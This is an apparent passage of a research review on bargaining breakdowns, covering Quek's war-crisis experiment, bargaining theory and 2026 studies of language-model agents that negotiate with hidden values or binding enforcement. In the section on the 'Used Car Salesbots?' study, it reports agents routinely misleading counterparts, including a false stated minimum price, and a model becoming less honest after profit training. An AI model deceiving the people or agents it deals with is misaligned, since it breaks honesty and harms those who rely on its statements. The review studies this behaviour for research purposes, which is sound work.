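Even with both switches on and a divisible prize, 17% of pairings ended in a fight. Quek traces most of the early fights to the offer that is optimal in theory. If A demands 7, B gets 3 points whether it agrees or fights. The theory assumes that B will agree, but a student playing B who feels cheated loses nothing by refusing. Offers of exactly 3 points accounted for 67%, 100% and 80% of the failures with enforcement in the first, second and third rounds.

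A demand of 7 was also a poor gamble. If every B accepts 4 points, A can get 6 for certain. Since a refusal leaves A with 3, demanding 7 gives A more on average only if more than three-quarters of opponents accept. The students played A in some rounds and B in others, with no practice rounds, so they had to learn this as they played. By the last three rounds, the rate with enforcement had fallen to an average of 6%.

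So most of the 17% came from inexperience and from payoffs that left B with no reason to agree. An experimenter can give B a reason to agree by dividing the prize more finely. With 100 points instead of 10, A could leave B 31 and give up almost nothing, and B would then lose points by refusing. Inexperience may be a bigger problem with language-model agents. A model that starts every negotiation with no memory of earlier ones could repeat, in every run, a beginner's mistake that students corrected by the eighth round.

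### Why hiding the cost of fighting made so little difference

Quek told players in the private group that the computer would assign a cost between 0 and 4, but he set everyone's cost to 2 so that the two information groups would differ only in what they believed. A question after the instructions confirmed that players thought the five values were equally likely.

This choice removed most of what the experiment could have shown about the information switch. A player who demands 6 or 7 risks a fight only with opponents whose cost is 0 or 1, and there were none. An opponent with a cost of 2 should accept either demand. If players had followed the theory exactly, the cell with enforcement and private costs would have had no fights, the same as the cell with public costs. The experiment could therefore show whether uncertainty changed what players demanded, but it hardly tested what happens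 when a player guesses wrong about an opponent who is willing to fight.

Drawing the costs honestly would fix this. The experimenter could still compare like with like by looking separately at the pairs in which both costs were 2, and would also see the opponents who cause the trouble. This would take more sessions, since only one pair in 25 would have that combination, but extra runs cost little with software agents, so the experimenter has no need to mislead anyone.

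The sample was also small. Each cell had roughly 85 pairings, and the same students appeared in many of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of ten points.

Quek limits his conclusion to one kind of private information, a modest cost of fighting, in a game where power is about to shift. Players knew each other's strength, for example. His historical work also makes it hard to dismiss private information as a cause of war. In at least eight of the 16 twentieth-century East Asian wars he examined, one side had misjudged the other's resolve just before the war, as the United States did with China in 1950. But private information is present in every crisis, so these cases can't show that the misjudgments caused the wars.

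The commitment result has better historical support. In at least eight of the wars, leaders pressed for action because they expected to become more vulnerable. After the American oil embargo of August 1941, Japan's planning director told an imperial conference that the country's liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July. Others at the conference argued that any concession would invite larger demands from a stronger United States.

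Experiments that varied information alone usually found a clearer effect. Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991) studied strikes using pairs in which only one bargainer knew how much money there was to divide. Quek cites their work in his summary of the economics literature, which says that bargaining breaks down more often when one side knows more, but that the evidence for particular equilibrium predictions is sometimes weak. The information-only experiments had no coming shift in power. In Quek's game without enforcement, B already had a sufficient reason to fight, so revealing the costs could do little to prevent fighting.

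### Design choices worth copying

Quek built his control condition in response to Tingley (2011), which studied commitment problems by varying the chance that two players would meet again, 0.3 in one condition and 0.7 in the other. Quek objects that players in both conditions could still worry about broken promises, so the experiment compared a weaker commitment problem with a stronger one. In his own control, the computer does not let A change the demand. Power shifts in the same way in both of his conditions, so the shift alone can't explain the difference between them. An enforcement program for AI agents should likewise remove the commitment problem entirely. If the agents suspect that the program might fail, the problem is only weaker, and any remaining breakdowns are hard to interpret.

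Half the students started with enforcement and half without, and Quek swapped the conditions after five rounds. In the group that lost enforcement, the rate of fights rose from 22% in round five to 67% in round six, and in the group that gained it, the rate fell from 63% to 25%. If one group had contained more aggressive people, its rate would have stayed high after the swap. Players carry habits over from the earlier rounds, so the experiment needs both orders. Testing language-model agents is simpler, because the experimenter can start the same model afresh in each condition.

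Quek then changed the rules to check that the result didn't depend on B waiting for an offer. In rounds 11 to 15, B could start a fight before hearing A's demand, and everyone knew the costs. Fights occurred in 73% of pairings without enforcement and 8% with it.

Before playing, the students answered four questions, including what they would earn from a fight in each stage. Without such questions, researchers couldn't tell a player who fights because of the commitment problem from one who has misread the payoffs. But answering them may also have helped the students reason through the game, since calculating that a fight in stage two leaves B with 1 point is the first step of the backward induction.

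Quek also presented the game as a crisis between countries rather than an abstract division of points. He hoped this would make players less generous, since people in many bargaining experiments share more than self-interest requires. The students earned about $20 each for an hour's play. These stakes are much smaller than those of a war, but the theory depends on the order and size of the payoffs, and the game reproduced those.

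### What researchers have run on AI agents

No published study found as of early December 2026 crosses all three switches with AI agents or repeats Quek's four conditions in a bargain between two agents. Researchers have mostly varied one switch and held the others fixed.

Several studies have varied information. *Who Should Know What?* compared three levels of disclosure across ten models, in markets where the program carried out every accepted deal, so enforcement was always on. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating agents their partner's preferences. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in their haggling test, *TERMS-Bench* (2026).

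*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five sets of contract terms in games between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with every payoff public. A seller chose whether to spend money adapting a product to one buyer, who might then refuse to pay for it. Sellers adapted in all 288 games where theory predicts they will, and in none of the 864 where it predicts they will enter but not adapt. Students who had earlier played four of the five versions for money adapted in 23% to 91% of pairs, depending on the contract. Agents like these might come much closer than Quek's students to the 0% and 100% predicted for his game, but nobody has yet run it on them.

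Experiments have so far tended to introduce enforcement and side payments together. In the board game used in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents need each other's chips to reach a goal. The researchers compared promises that an agent could break with contracts that a program carried out, and in one type of contract the agents paid each other in points. They didn't test promises of points that agents were free to break, so the effect of the payment can't be separated from the effect of enforcement. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested contracts of the same kind, with payments that depend on what each player does. It compared them with repeated play, reputation and a trusted mediator, but did not combine them.

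The closest experiment to a cross of information and enforcement used a market rather than a two-party bargain. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) had four GPT-5.1 sellers compete for four GPT-5.1 customers. Each seller knew whether a customer had a large or a small problem, but the customer did not. In some markets, customers could verify which treatment they had received, so a seller couldn't provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. In others, the seller was liable and had to solve the problem. In theory, either rule would double total income, from 12 to 24. In one-off markets, trade largely collapsed unless sellers were liable or were instructed to care about overall efficiency. Verifiability resembles a partial information switch and liability a partial enforcement switch, but no market had both. Erlei and Meub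 left liability out of their repeated markets, reasoning that it had already solved the problem in the one-off ones, so their results don't show how it would combine with reputation.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) comes closest to Fearon's subject. In each period, two agents decide whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. With four models and 80 games per condition, 65% of the basic games ended in an attack. Letting the agents send each other non-binding messages lowered this to 42.5%. Telling them instead that the game would last exactly ten periods raised it to 100%, because an agent that expects an attack in the last period has reason to attack in the one before, and so on back to the start. Chupilkin changed one feature at a time, so it remains unknown whether messages would still help agents who knew when the game would end. He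 lists asymmetric information and shifting power, the two obstacles in Quek's game, among the extensions still to be tried.

The number of runs is probably not the obstacle. Running 100 negotiations in each of the eight cells would make 800 in total, fewer than the 1,440 games in the main study by Yao and colleagues.

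## What does revealing private values show?

Disclosure made little difference in Quek's game, where B had another reason to fight. In an ordinary sale, with no shift in power and no doubt about delivery, hidden values can stop good deals on their own, even if neither bargainer makes a mistake. For some sales, theory gives the exact share of good deals that must fail. An experimenter should expect at least that share to fail when the information switch is off and nothing else is wrong.

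### Why a rational seller risks losing a good deal

Suppose a seller would accept anything above 30 for an item and can name one price. The most the buyer would pay is between 0 and 100, and the seller considers every amount in that range equally likely. If the seller asks 31, it almost never loses a possible sale, but each sale earns it only 1. If it asks 65, it earns 35 from the 35% of buyers who accept, an average of 12.25 per buyer, and no other price does better. Buyers with limits between 30 and 65 walk away, and they are half of the buyers with whom a deal was possible.

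Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that changing the bargaining rules can't always eliminate this loss. Their theorem applies when each side knows only its own value, neither cares about risk, the two values are independent, and they come from overlapping ranges in which every value is possible. Under these conditions, no set of rules leads rational bargainers to trade every time the buyer values the item more, unless an outsider pays a subsidy or someone has to take part at an expected loss. This includes rules that let the two sides haggle for longer, name prices at the same moment, or each confide their value to a broker.

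The proof only needs to cover brokers who give neither side a reason to lie, because such a broker can reproduce the outcome of any bargaining game. The broker asks both sides for their values, works out what each would have done in the game, and imposes the result. A side that gained by lying to this broker could also have gained by playing the original game differently, so neither has a reason to lie.

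However, the broker has to reward both sides for revealing their true values. A seller who would accept 20 could claim to need 60, so the broker must leave it at least as much profit as that claim would earn, and the same goes for the buyer. If a deal goes through whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does, these rewards add up to more than the deals are worth. When both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a pair gains 1/6 on average from making all such deals, and an outsider would have to add at least another 1/6.

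The theorem's conditions matter when designing an experiment, because hidden values need not block deals. If every seller would accept 50 and every buyer would pay 50, a fixed price of 50 completes every deal. A fixed price can also be enough when there are gaps between the possible values. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A price of 2, which either side may refuse, produces a sale exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

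### The breakdown rate when both values lie between 0 and 1

In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed a game in which a buyer and a seller each submit one sealed price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

Let *s* be the seller's value and *v* the buyer's, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the buyer always bids ⅔*v* + 1/12, so its bids are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4. If the seller raises its asking price *a* slightly, it gains half the increase on every sale that still happens, because the price is the average of the bid and the asking price. It also loses the sales where the bid was only just high enough, each worth *a* − *s* to the seller. The gain and the loss balance when ½(¾ − *a*) = *a* − *s*, which gives *a* = ⅔*s* +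 ¼. The same reasoning for a buyer facing this seller gives a bid of ⅔*v* + 1/12. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form an equilibrium, known as the linear equilibrium.

A seller with a value of 0.3 therefore asks 0.45. A buyer with a value of 0.6 bids about 0.48, and they trade at about 0.47. A buyer with a value of 0.5 bids only about 0.42, so there is no trade, although any price between 0.3 and 0.5 would have benefited both. In general, the bid, ⅔*v* + 1/12, reaches the ask, ⅔*s* + ¼, only when *v* exceeds *s* by at least ¼.

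The buyer values the item more than the seller does in half of all pairs, and by at least ¼ in 9/32 of all pairs. Only pairs with a gap of at least ¼ trade, so 9/16 of the good deals happen and 7/16, or about 44%, fail. The deals that fail are the least valuable ones, so the two sides still keep 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains.

Better rules wouldn't lower that 44%. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that with these values, under any rules, the gap between the buyer's and seller's values must average at least ½ among the pairs that trade. Among all the pairs that ought to trade, the average gap is only ⅓, so some of them have to fail. The fewest fail when the pairs with the smallest gaps don't trade and the average gap among the rest is exactly ½. This happens when every pair with a gap below ¼ fails to trade, as in the linear equilibrium.

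Rational bargainers can also do much worse. If the seller always asks 1 and the buyer always bids 0, neither can gain by changing alone, and they never trade. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information*, a 1989 paper, describes two infinite families of equilibria for this game, with efficiency ranging from the best achievable to zero. People seem to avoid the inefficient ones. In the eight experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, subjects captured a large part of the possible gains, and their bids broadly fitted the linear equilibrium.

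The 44% figure applies only to this distribution of values, so an experimenter who uses another has to work out the corresponding rate. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best possible rules preserve at least half of the total gains, whatever the distributions, and that no higher fraction holds in every case.

If 44% of good deals fail in the uniform game with the information switch off, there is no need to suspect hostility or incompetence. A 70% failure rate would need further explanation, though a poor equilibrium could be the cause. A 5% failure rate would be just as informative, because two bargainers each pursuing their own profit could not complete that many deals without knowing each other's values.

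### What language models do when the values stay hidden

Some language models close more deals than that theory allows. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds among five models. The strongest was OpenAI's o3, now an old model. Each side knew only its own limit. When a deal could benefit both sides, the models agreed in 86% to 98% of negotiations, depending on the model and its role.

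Most items in the study's catalogue came from Craigslist, and for these the researchers set the low market price at half the high one. If the low price is 100, the seller's limit falls between 60 and 90 and the buyer's between 40 and 210. Under Myerson and Satterthwaite's condition, rational bargainers with those limits could complete at most about 89% of the good deals. This figure is rough because it assumes that both sides know the ranges, and the other listings had different ranges. But o3 agreed in 98% of cases as a buyer and 96% as a seller, so some agents probably settled when a strict profit-maximiser would have held out. GPT-4.1 sellers facing o3 also sold at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations where no good deal existed.

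*Used Car Salesbots?* looked at what the agents tell each other. Five models haggled over ten cheap groceries and household goods, with 80 trials per model in each of four conditions: both sides knew both price limits, only the buyer did, only the seller did, or neither did. In a separate call, GPT-5.2 read each conversation alongside the true limits and scored honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. It scored credulity on a similar scale, with 2 for weighing claims critically.

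When neither side knew the other's limit, average honesty ranged from 0.96 to 1.81 across models and roles, so the typical agent misled its counterpart. One Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about a dollar above its real one. Average credulity ranged from 1.44 to 2.05. When only one side did not know the other's limit, that side's credulity was higher, at 2.25 to 2.69, while the informed side scored only 1.01 to 1.26 for honesty.

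Despite all this misdirection, the agents reached a deal in 97.5% to 100% of trials in every condition. We can learn little from this about whether hidden values block deals, because the researchers set every seller's limit at or below a certain price and every buyer's at or above it. For rice, sellers would accept between $1.20 and $2.10 and buyers would pay between $2.10 and $3.00, so a price of $2.10 always worked. The theorem doesn't apply, and rational agents could have agreed every time. Revealing the limits could have raised the deal rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

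The side whose limit was revealed took most of the gain, although theory predicts that the informed side will use its knowledge to hold out for a better deal. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer took 58% to 70% of the gain. When only the buyer knew both, the seller took 62% to 68%. The researchers attribute this to the uninformed side opening with an ambitious price and the informed side conceding towards it.

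The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit in one role, and it won better prices but became less honest. When they trained it in both roles against itself, the two copies closed fewer deals than the untrained model. In conditions where one side lacked information, their combined gain fell by as much as 14% of what was available. Negotiations between today's agents may therefore rarely break down partly because the agents concede readily, and a company that trains agents for profit would have reason to remove that tendency.

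Hidden values can also reduce agents' gains even when negotiations don't break down. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had groups of three trade coloured chips with private values. In the three-colour version, people captured 59% of the possible gains and language-model agents from 2024 captured up to 62%. A program that calculated the most profitable proposal each turn reached 74% to 80%, depending on the version. People and models had similar totals, but people proposed trades that looked fair and were refused more often, while the models made generous offers to each other and accepted most of them. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, only the buyer had private information, and theory predicts agreement within two rounds whenever a good deal exists. An information problem would therefore cause delay, so the researchers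 counted rounds and measured how much of the gain remained after the delay.

### How much to reveal, and to whom

An experimenter can reveal only some of the private information. Different ways of revealing it test different explanations for bargaining failure, and some shouldn't affect a rational agent. Suppose a seller with a cost of 40 can make only one offer, and the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 100.

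| What the experimenter reveals | Seller's best offer | Good deals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the range | 70 | Half |
| To both, that a good deal exists | 70 | Half |
| To the buyer, the seller's cost | 70 | Half |
| To the seller, the buyer's value | Just under that value | None |

Telling both sides that a good deal exists should change nothing, because the seller's offer only matters when one does. If this setting nevertheless reduces breakdowns, the agents had probably been giving up on negotiations they thought were hopeless. Similarly, a buyer who can only accept or refuse gains nothing from knowing the seller's cost. Only the side that makes the demand needs to know more, as in Fearon's crisis. If disclosure to the buyer alone reduces breakdowns, the buyer may have been refusing profitable offers because it suspected the seller of greed.

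When the two sides trade several goods, the experimenter can reveal how the other side ranks them without revealing how much it values each. The ranking is enough to show which goods should change hands. If it fixes most of the failures, the agents were struggling to find a good trade, and exact values would mainly help them argue over how to divide the gains. The experimenter can also give an agent only an accurate estimate of the other side's position, which mostly tests how well the agent uses it.

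It also matters whether each side knows what the other has learned. Suppose A privately learns that a fight would cost B 30, and demands 90 of the 100. If B thinks A is still guessing, B may refuse, hoping A will decide that B is a tougher opponent and lower the demand to 70. If B knows that A knows its cost, B has no reason to bluff. An experiment that tells each side the other's values, but not that the other side has been told too, may leave much of the information problem in place.

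Finally, a seller can learn the buyer's limit from the experimenter's instructions or from a message sent by the buyer. The experimenter vouches for the number in the instructions, but the honesty scores above give the seller good reason to doubt the buyer's message. Running both versions with the same number shows whether deals fail because the seller doesn't know the limit or because it doesn't trust the buyer. If only the experimenter's figure prevents failed deals, the agents could already communicate but had no reason to believe each other.

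### Ten models, three markets and three levels of disclosure

The most thorough test of the information switch on AI agents so far is *Who Should Know What?* by Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues. They ran ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in three markets and told every agent to maximise its own gain. In the main study, each model negotiated against copies of itself.

| Market | Least disclosure | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
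|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents swap goods, up to eight messages | Own values | Plus the other's ranking of the goods | Plus the other's exact values |
| One seller and one buyer haggle, up to two, four or six messages | Own value | Plus the fact that a good deal exists | Plus the other's exact value |
| Three buyers and three sellers submit one sealed price each | Own value | Plus the order of buyers by value and sellers by cost | Plus everyone's exact value or cost |

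The researchers scored the best offer anyone made separately from the final outcome. In swaps and haggling, the best offer is the highest-scoring proposal that would have left neither agent worse off. In auctions, it is the gain that would have resulted if every profitable buyer-seller pair formed by the price rankings had traded, even where the buyer's bid was below the seller's price. A low best offer means that nobody found the good deal. Subtracting the outcome from the best offer gives the gains that the agents found but then lost in the bargaining.

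In haggling, every deal creates the same total gain, so the researchers scored how evenly the two sides shared it. An even split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. If the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 60, a price of 50 scores 1 and a price of 58 scores 0.36.

Full disclosure eliminated most of GPT-5.1's breakdowns in this market. With a limit of four messages, its agreement rate rose from 70% under coarse disclosure (21 of 30 negotiations) to 93.3% (28 of 30). All 30 negotiations had a profitable price, so a deal was possible even in the two that still failed. By the logic of the eight-cell table, most of the original breakdowns were therefore information problems. But the balance score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24, which would be a change from a 70–30 split to about 94–6 if every deal had been equally lopsided. Grok 4.7, with a limit of six messages, went from 80% agreement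 to 100%, while its balance score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Its agents agreed to unfair prices even though they had proposed fair ones, with the balance score of their best offers rising from 0.79 to 0.97.

This is roughly what theory predicts when one side makes the last real offer. With only two messages, the first agent names a price and the other takes it or leaves it. Moving from coarse to full disclosure raised GPT-5.1 sellers' share of the gain from 68.8% to 97.3% when they went first and cut it from 27.4% to 0.4% when they went second. Longer conversations usually made the split more even. Under full disclosure, Claude Opus 5.5's balance score rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. GPT-5.1's disclosure would look like a success if we counted only breakdowns, although one side barely gained from the deal. A human, or an agent that cares about fairness, might refuse such terms,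 and then disclosure could raise the breakdown rate.

In the auctions, disclosure did cause breakdowns. Total gains fell for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5's gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum under coarse disclosure to 64.1% under full disclosure, and Grok 4.7's from 97.4% to 62.1%. Ranking the submitted prices still matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and those pairs could have earned over 99% of the maximum. Trades failed because sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less.

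Hiding private values kept both sides' demands modest. Suppose a seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 80. A seller who knows only its own cost may ask 50, because each extra point increases the risk of losing the sale. Once it can see the 80, it may ask 70. The buyer, who can now see the 40, may bid 50. Any price between 40 and 80 would benefit both, but the bid is below the ask, and the one-shot auction gives neither a chance to adjust. The larger the gain to share, the more room both have to overreach. In markets where even the last worthwhile trade offered a large gain, full disclosure reduced the number of completed trades for nine models.

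Revealing private values can therefore fix one kind of breakdown and cause another. Across the eight cells, information would get a positive share of the credit in GPT-5.1's haggling and a negative share in Claude Opus 5.5's auctions. If an experiment finds no overall effect of disclosure, the two effects may have cancelled out. The experimenter has to compare the offers as well as the outcomes to detect this.

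Revealing exact values is worth the extra conflict when agents would otherwise miss good trades. With only two kinds of goods, GPT-6 Sol reached 97.7% of the maximum gain when it knew just the other side's ranking, and 90.8% when it knew the exact values. Agents that knew the exact values more often replaced a good offer with one that gave them more but left the pair with less overall. In markets where the second agent had more to gain from this tactic, GPT-6 Sol's use of it rose from 0.63 to 1.50 times per negotiation. The second agent gained 11 percentage points of the maximum gain, and the first lost 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 72.1% to 85.6% because exact values helped it find better trades. With ten kinds of goods, where good trades are harder to find, exact values improved results for nine of the ten models, including GPT-5.1, which rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

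The agents could also learn each other's private values by talking. When the researchers raised the limit from two messages to twelve, GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 points under least disclosure and only 2.8 under full disclosure. Hidden information therefore looks more harmful under a short limit, because the agents have little time to draw it out.

Disclosure also prevented some mistakes that had nothing to do with strategy. Claude Sonnet 5 agents accepted loss-making deals in 8 of 90 negotiations under least disclosure, 5 under coarse disclosure and none under full disclosure. In 11 of these 13 cases, the agent had reasoned privately that it should refuse. It is unclear how seeing the other side's value prevented these mistakes. An experimenter who saw only the overall improvement might credit all of it to the end of bluffing.

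These results come from one run of each negotiation at low reasoning effort, so they don't show how much a model's results would vary across repeated runs. Every haggling market contained a profitable price, so the study can't show whether disclosure also stops agents from agreeing when they shouldn't. Pairs of different models behaved less predictably than pairs of the same model. When the gain was small, full disclosure improved the haggling score for all six pairings tested, by 7.7 to 77.7 points. When the gain was large, it lowered the score for the three pairings that included GPT-5.1, by 13.3 to 28.4 points.

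The researchers also tried giving the exact values to a mediator, a third copy of the model told to maximise the pair's total gain. It proposed one trade, which both agents could privately accept or refuse. In direct negotiation, four models all did better with coarse than with full disclosure. With the mediator, full disclosure worked best and produced nearly the maximum gain. The comparison can't isolate the cause, because the goal, instructions and rules changed along with the recipient of the information, but it suggests that a market designer might do better to show private values to a neutral program than to the opponents.

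### Disclosure that the agents control

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what to reveal. Agents could instead decide for themselves, if they had some way to prove their values. Economists have long known that this option alone can be enough for every value to become known. Suppose a seller knows that a buyer's value is 60, 80 or 100. A buyer with a value of 60 will prove it to get a low price. If a buyer proves nothing, the seller can then infer that the value is 80 or 100, so a buyer with a value of 80 has reason to prove it too. The seller can then infer that a buyer who still proves nothing has a value of 100.

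This chain breaks if the proof is costly, if the seller isn't sure that the buyer can supply it, or if it also reveals something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example of the last problem, similar to the earlier case of the country with a secret technology. One country proposes a division of territory without knowing whether a second country's army is strong, so it may risk offering terms that would lead a strong country to fight. Inspectors could prove the army's strength, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

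Suppose the first country would gain 5 from a sneak attack on the right place and lose 10 from an attack on the wrong one. If it had to guess, it would lose 2.5 on average, so it would not attack. After an inspection, it would know where to attack and gain 5 for certain. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the war happens even though both sides could have proved everything.

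DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that discloses information only under certain conditions. Each side submits a program that can examine the other's program before revealing anything. The second country's program could reveal the country's strength only to a program that commits to a fair division and no sneak attack, and otherwise reveal nothing and fight. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices, rational players can reach any feasible outcome in which each gets at least what it could secure if the others punished it while keeping their own secrets, including every fully efficient outcome of that kind.

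In the sale with values between 0 and 1, every trade that benefits both sides would then happen. Both sides could submit programs that reveal their values to each other, trade at the midpoint whenever the buyer's value is higher, and refuse to trade with any other program. A seller who kept its value secret would make no sale, so it has no reason to hide it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a seller can misreport its value, and here the seller can only reveal the truth or nothing.

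DiGiovanni and Clifton present these abilities as beyond current systems and as an upper limit on how well transparent agents could cooperate. A laboratory version is easier because the experimenter already knows the true values and can run the device for the agents. The experimenter could compare three settings: automatic disclosure, an option to prove one's value, and an option to prove it only under certain conditions. If agents choose to disclose only when they can attach conditions, they probably feared how the other side would use the information.

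However, a program that reveals a player's private value only in return for a promise also has to make the other side keep that promise. Conditional disclosure therefore switches on some enforcement as well as information. To learn which prevents the breakdowns, the experimenter also needs a condition in which agreements are binding but values stay hidden.

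## What does binding enforcement show?

The experimenter can enforce a deal by having a program carry out its terms, as in Quek's experiment, where the computer froze A's first demand, or by penalizing agents that break it. A penalty that is too small leaves the commitment problem in place, so the experimenter has to work out its size for each deal.

### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a buyer agent pays a seller agent 60 points today for a report that the seller will write next week. The report is worth 100 points to the buyer and costs the seller 40 to write. If the seller delivers the report, it ends up 20 ahead and the buyer 40 ahead. If the seller keeps the points and writes nothing, it ends up 60 ahead and the buyer 60 behind.

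Once the seller has been paid, it saves 40 points by not writing the report. If the penalty is 30, the seller still gains 10 by cheating. At 40 it is indifferent, so any penalty above 40 makes delivering the better choice. The price doesn't affect this threshold, because the seller already has the 60 points when it decides whether to deliver. An enforced refund would also be enough, since the seller would lose 60 points to save 40.

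This assumes that the buyer can always prove the breach. If the buyer can prove it only half the time, a penalty of 50 costs the seller 25 on average, so cheating is profitable again unless the penalty exceeds 80. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain from breach divided by the probability of proving it.

*The Institutional Window* (2026), a study of liability clauses, applies the same correction to the damages a client needs to recover its loss. Outside the laboratory, the law may not allow damages that high, because courts in common-law countries can strike down agreed damages that are out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in enforcing the contract. The study assumes that American courts will enforce damages equal to the loss and British courts about three times the loss. Under that assumption, an American client would be fully covered only if it could prove fault every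 time. An experimenter has an easier job because the software records every breach.

The threshold can also be used to test whether a seller compares the penalty with what it saves by cheating. In the example, a seller that does so should cheat when the penalty is 30 and deliver when it is 50. If it cheats equally often at both levels, it isn't making that comparison. It may deliver out of a habit of keeping promises, or fail to deliver because it forgot, and a larger penalty wouldn't change either behavior.

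### Programs, penalties, mediators and repeated play

A program can carry out only the steps it controls, such as transferring points, releasing a payment from escrow or unlocking a file. An agreement made up of such steps is a self-executing contract. A program can't make a seller write a report, so a promise to write one needs a penalty or escrow.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, make the same distinction between devices that bind an agent's actions and devices that penalise it for breaking a commitment. They built a binding device for agents that learn by trial and error. Each agent announces what it plans to do, sees the others' plans and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, the environment carries out the joint plan. If any declines, all of them act freely, so no agent is bound unless the others are too.

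A mediator is a third party that makes decisions for agents who delegate to it. Tewolde and colleagues tested one in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, so two selfish players end with 1 each. A mediator can change this by cooperating for both players if both delegate and defecting for a player who delegates alone. If the other player has delegated, delegating too earns 2 points and refusing earns at most 1. If the other player hasn't delegated, delegating loses nothing, because the mediator defects just as a selfish player would.

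Repeated play can make honesty worthwhile without binding anyone. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive the condition in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. Let *R* be what an agent earns from a deal that both sides keep, *T* what it earns by cheating, and *P* what it earns once its partner stops cooperating for good. Honesty is worthwhile if the agent values the next deal at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) times as much as the current one. For the seller of the report, *R* is 20, *T* is 60 and *P* is 0, so the fraction is 40/60. The seller therefore does better by writing the reports if each deal is at least two-thirds likely to be followed by another. This also requires the buyer to notice every breach and never forgive one.

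Each of these forms has weaknesses, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists several. Legal contracts leave things unspecified and are costly to enforce. A mediator may pursue its own interests. Reputation works only if others can observe an agent's conduct accurately and the agent cares about the future. Two agents that show each other their program code can still change it afterwards. In a laboratory, the experimenter can remove most of the weaknesses of programs and mediators. Repeated play is a poor choice for the enforcement switch because, like Tingley's design, it can weaken the commitment problem without removing it.

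### How the forms compare

Tewolde and colleagues tested all of these forms except the simple self-executing kind on the same models. They used four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game in which players contribute to a common fund, a pricing game in which sellers undercut each other, and a trust game. The players were GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning, all released in 2024 or 2025. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and matched it with every other model, three times per combination.

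The table puts the average result on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| What the researchers added to the game | Average result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| New partner each round, with a record that covers the partner's own past partners | 23% |
| New partner each round, with a record of that partner's games only | 32% |
| Same partner each round | 59% |
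| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract with payments that depend on what each player does | 80% |

Every player knew all the payoffs, so hidden information can't explain the 7%. The rise to 70% under the mediator is a clear sign of a commitment problem, because the mediator transfers no points between the players. The contracts also allow side payments, so their extra ten percentage points are harder to interpret.

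In theory, each of these additions except the simpler record lets perfectly rational players cooperate at every stage of the game, though universal defection also remains possible with all of them. Tewolde and colleagues therefore didn't expect such different results. The results differed partly because some models used the mechanisms badly. Under the mediator, GPT-4o reached 24%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the two versions of Gemini reached between 76% and 87%. GPT-4o often understood that delegating was the best choice but still acted at random to "stay unpredictable". When the researchers simulated a population in which successful models gradually replaced unsuccessful ones, the average rose to 99% or more with the same partner, with the mediator and with contracts.

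The agents also had to write the contracts and the mediators' plans themselves. Each proposed one, all of them voted, and the winner took effect only for those who accepted it. In the trust game, one player decides whether to hand over more money and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. If the first hands it over, the second gets 10 by sharing and 20 by keeping everything, so the contract has to charge the second player more than 10 for keeping. A penalty that is too small fails even if a program enforces it perfectly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's proposals made cooperation a stable choice 83% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models' proposals.

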